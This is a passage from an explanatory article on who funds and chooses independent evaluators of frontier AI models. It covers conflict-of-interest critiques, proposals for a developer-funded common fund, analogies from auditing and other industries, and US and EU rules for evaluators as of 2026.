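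Bak-Coleman gives examples. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was also a founding adviser to Transluce. Page Hedley, who runs a Forum member called Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI on policy and worked for Longview Philanthropy, a charity linked to effective altruism. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with its donations, and many of its supporters see advanced AI as a threat to humanity.)

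He then applies METR's own test, under which a conflict of interest exists if a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less. He asks readers to imagine that the companies are BP and Shell, that their investors fund a charity called "Carboniferous Giving", and that the charity pays an evaluator called "Cleaner Futures". Most people would probably not call Cleaner Futures independent.

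The comparison works for donors who own AI shares, because a reassuring report may make them richer. It works less well for donors who give because they think AI could kill everyone. An evaluator that relies on these donors might worry about disappointing them by finding nothing alarming. They are more like an anti-smoking charity that pays for cigarette tests, where any bias would run against the manufacturer.

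A donor to the evaluator could own a large stake in Anthropic and also fear what its models might do. Readers who know this still can't tell which way the donor's interests might bias the result, so they have no basis for adjusting it up or down.

Bak-Coleman expects people to reply that some billionaires have moved their shares into charitable vehicles, and that former employees have sold theirs or changed their minds. He answers that the structure matters more than what any individual did or intended, and that evaluators need the public to see them as independent.

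He dismisses these replies too quickly. An evaluator who has sold her shares no longer gains when the price rises, which is the purpose of a rule against shareholdings. The reply about charitable vehicles is weaker. A billionaire who gives $1 billion of AI shares to a charity can no longer spend the money, but if the shares double in value, the charity has another $1 billion to give away, and some of that may go to evaluators.

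Public trust matters, since an honest report achieves little if nobody believes it. But distrust doesn't show that a report is wrong. To find out whether it is, researchers could compare what donor-funded, developer-paid and government evaluators report about the same models, as Cochrane's reviewers did with drug trials. There are probably too few public evaluations so far for a good comparison.

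Shared outlook is the strongest part of his criticism, because it could affect results even if nobody had money at stake. Suppose three evaluators each have a 30% chance of missing a danger. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it about 3% of the time. If they trained together, read the same papers and look in the same places, that chance could be close to 30%. A developer could then truthfully report that three outside organisations had found nothing, and readers would be far too reassured.

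Kalkar and colleagues share this worry. They cite a warning about an ideological "monoculture" among evaluators from researchers at the Center for Democracy & Technology, which is itself a member of the Forum. They also complain that evaluators concentrate on catastrophes and neglect everyday harms. Like the evaluators they criticise, they have interests. Their organisations work on AI evaluation, and two of them run a project that tests AI in ordinary use, so they could benefit if governments widened the range of evaluations.

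Bak-Coleman has his own outlook on AI risk too. He calls claims that AI is poised to destroy humanity "crank claims", and someone who thinks this is likely to see less value in evaluators who look for catastrophic risks. His chart of connections links to its sources, so readers can check the connections without sharing his views. He also disclosed that he used AI extensively to make the chart.

Hardly any donors are neutral, so recruiting donors with different opinions would help more than looking for donors with none. The ICML study of system cards found that a small number of funders already support much of the outside evaluation. If insurers, consumer groups and governments contributed as well as people who fear catastrophe, evaluators would be less likely to all share one group's blind spots.

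### A common fund

Koivula and Tlaie proposed in July 2025 that developers pay into a fund that would select and pay evaluators. Each developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million on spending of $19 billion to $100 billion. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, and evaluators would move to a different company after a set period.

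The industry could easily afford this. AVERI's $13 million budget covers 14 people for two years, or about $460,000 per person a year. At that rate, placing six evaluators in each of nine companies would cost about $25 million a year. Evaluators with rare technical skills might cost twice as much, but $50 million is still only a quarter of the $200 million a year that Anthropic expects to invest, on average, in its partnership with Accenture.

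A developer that dislikes the evaluators can stop paying into a voluntary fund. Koivula and Tlaie also suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, should provide the initial funding. That may be the quickest way to start, but the developers would then help set the rules for choosing their evaluators.

Kalkar and colleagues propose making payment compulsory. They looked at how other industries pay for scrutiny. They call the evaluators independent verification organisations (IVOs).

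| Arrangement | Who pays | Who controls the review | Weakness as a model for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy: US accounting oversight board (PCAOB) | Listed companies and brokers, by law | The board supervises auditors, whom companies still hire | Pays for supervision and leaves issuer pays in place |
| Regulator's review: UK Financial Conduct Authority | The firm under review | A reviewer appointed by the regulator or by the firm | The firm may still choose its reviewer |
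| Trust: Meta's Oversight Board | Meta, through an irrevocable trust | Board members, whose contracts are with the trust | Meta decides whether to add more money |
| Joint funding: Health Effects Institute | US environmental regulator and the motor industry | Committees separate from the funders | Needs continuing public money |

The trust that funds Meta's Oversight Board received an initial $130 million that Meta can't take back. Board members also have some protection against dismissal, because separate trustees must agree before their contracts are ended. But the money will eventually run out, and members who want the board to survive need Meta to be willing to fund it again. An AI developer could put an evaluator in the same position without ever threatening it.

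The British regulator's reviews are useful because the regulator can appoint the reviewer and make the firm pay. Doing the same for AI would be the simplest reform because it needs no new fund, but it requires a regulator that knows which evaluators are competent.

Kalkar and colleagues combine several of these ideas. One body would decide which evaluators are qualified. A fund administrator with its own governing board would collect the fees, assign the evaluators and pay them. Neither developers nor evaluators would help govern the administrator.

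A law would require Northmoor to pay its fee for Heron 2's evaluation in advance. Qualified evaluators would submit plans stating what they would test and what access they needed, and a committee would compare their competence before looking at their prices. Northmoor could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict or a gap in its skills, but couldn't pick the one it preferred. Quillon would have to explain its $2 million server contract to the committee.

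The administrator would pay the chosen evaluator after each stage of the work, such as collecting the data or submitting the final report. The administrator would not need to see the findings, so it couldn't easily reward favorable ones. It would also keep a reserve for repeating tests, which could fund backchecks like those in Gujarat. Neither Northmoor nor the original evaluator could block the use of this reserve.

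Under the plan, evaluators would compete for work or take turns, rather than being chosen by lottery as in Gujarat. This makes it easier to match their skills to the test but leaves them dependent on the committee's good opinion. The committee would therefore need members who disagree about AI, or Bak-Coleman's criticism would apply to the reformed system too.

The fees could also create dependence. US drug companies have paid fees towards the government's review of their products since 1992, and a regulator that relies on an industry's money may become reluctant to slow that industry down. Making the fee compulsory reduces this danger, because no single company can withdraw its share. Kalkar and colleagues also want a publicly accountable body to approve the fund's budget and fees, and an outsider to audit the fund every year.

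Much of this is still only a proposal. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that the fund administrator and several of the other bodies do not exist yet or have no mandate to do this work.

### What laws require of evaluators

Most of the new laws address who may evaluate a developer, but they contain much less about who chooses the evaluator. The American entries below follow Kalkar and colleagues' summary of the legislation as of October 2026.

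| Measure | Status and dates | Must developers be evaluated? | Rule about the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Published in 2025 | Yes, in some situations, if they signed the code | Independent, with free access to the model |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026; audits from 2028 | Yes, large frontier developers every year | "Competent" and "financially independent" of frontier companies |
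| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026; designation by 2028 | No | Must show expertise, independence and documented methods to be designated |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026; registration by 2029 | No | AI auditors must register with the state |
| White House accord | Signed September 2026 | Only by voluntary promise | Independent and external |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress July 2026 | Would be, for large frontier developers every six months | Would need a licence through the Department of Commerce |

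The European code helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Koivula and Tlaie note that the code specifies when independent assessments are required. Kahn reports that developers of models that could pose "systemic risks" must give outside evaluators free access for testing. This makes access part of the developer's duty, which is better than treating it as a favour the evaluator has to repay.

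Illinois has passed the strongest American rule so far, because from 2028 it will require outside audits by financially independent auditors. If "financially independent" rules out taking the audit fee from the developer, someone else will have to pay the auditor. If it rules out only shares, loans and other business, developers can continue to choose their auditors and pay them directly. The law names no authority to decide which auditors qualify, so the first disputes may end up in court.

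California regulates evaluators but doesn't require developers to use them. Under SB 813, a state agency designates organisations that can show they are independent, and under AB 1405, auditors must put their names on a public register. These rules could stop an unqualified firm from presenting itself as an approved evaluator, but Northmoor could still hire a poor one.

Connecticut is running a pilot in which the state can approve up to five evaluators. A company that passes can use the result as evidence in civil cases. This gives developers a reason to volunteer, but it also makes a pass from a lenient evaluator more valuable, so the state will have to watch the evaluators closely.

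The White House accord adds a public promise that critics can quote if a developer breaks it, but companies still choose their evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues class the accord as self-regulation and fear it will devalue independent verification.

If Congress passed the FRONTIER AI Act, evaluations would be compulsory nationwide and twice as frequent as in Illinois, and CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, would develop frameworks for them. Licensing would exclude the least competent evaluators, and the threat of losing a licence could discourage the rest from being too lenient. But the US government officially recognised the credit rating agencies before 2008, and banks could still choose among them. If developers may also choose among licensed evaluators, they will have the same reason to look for a lenient one.
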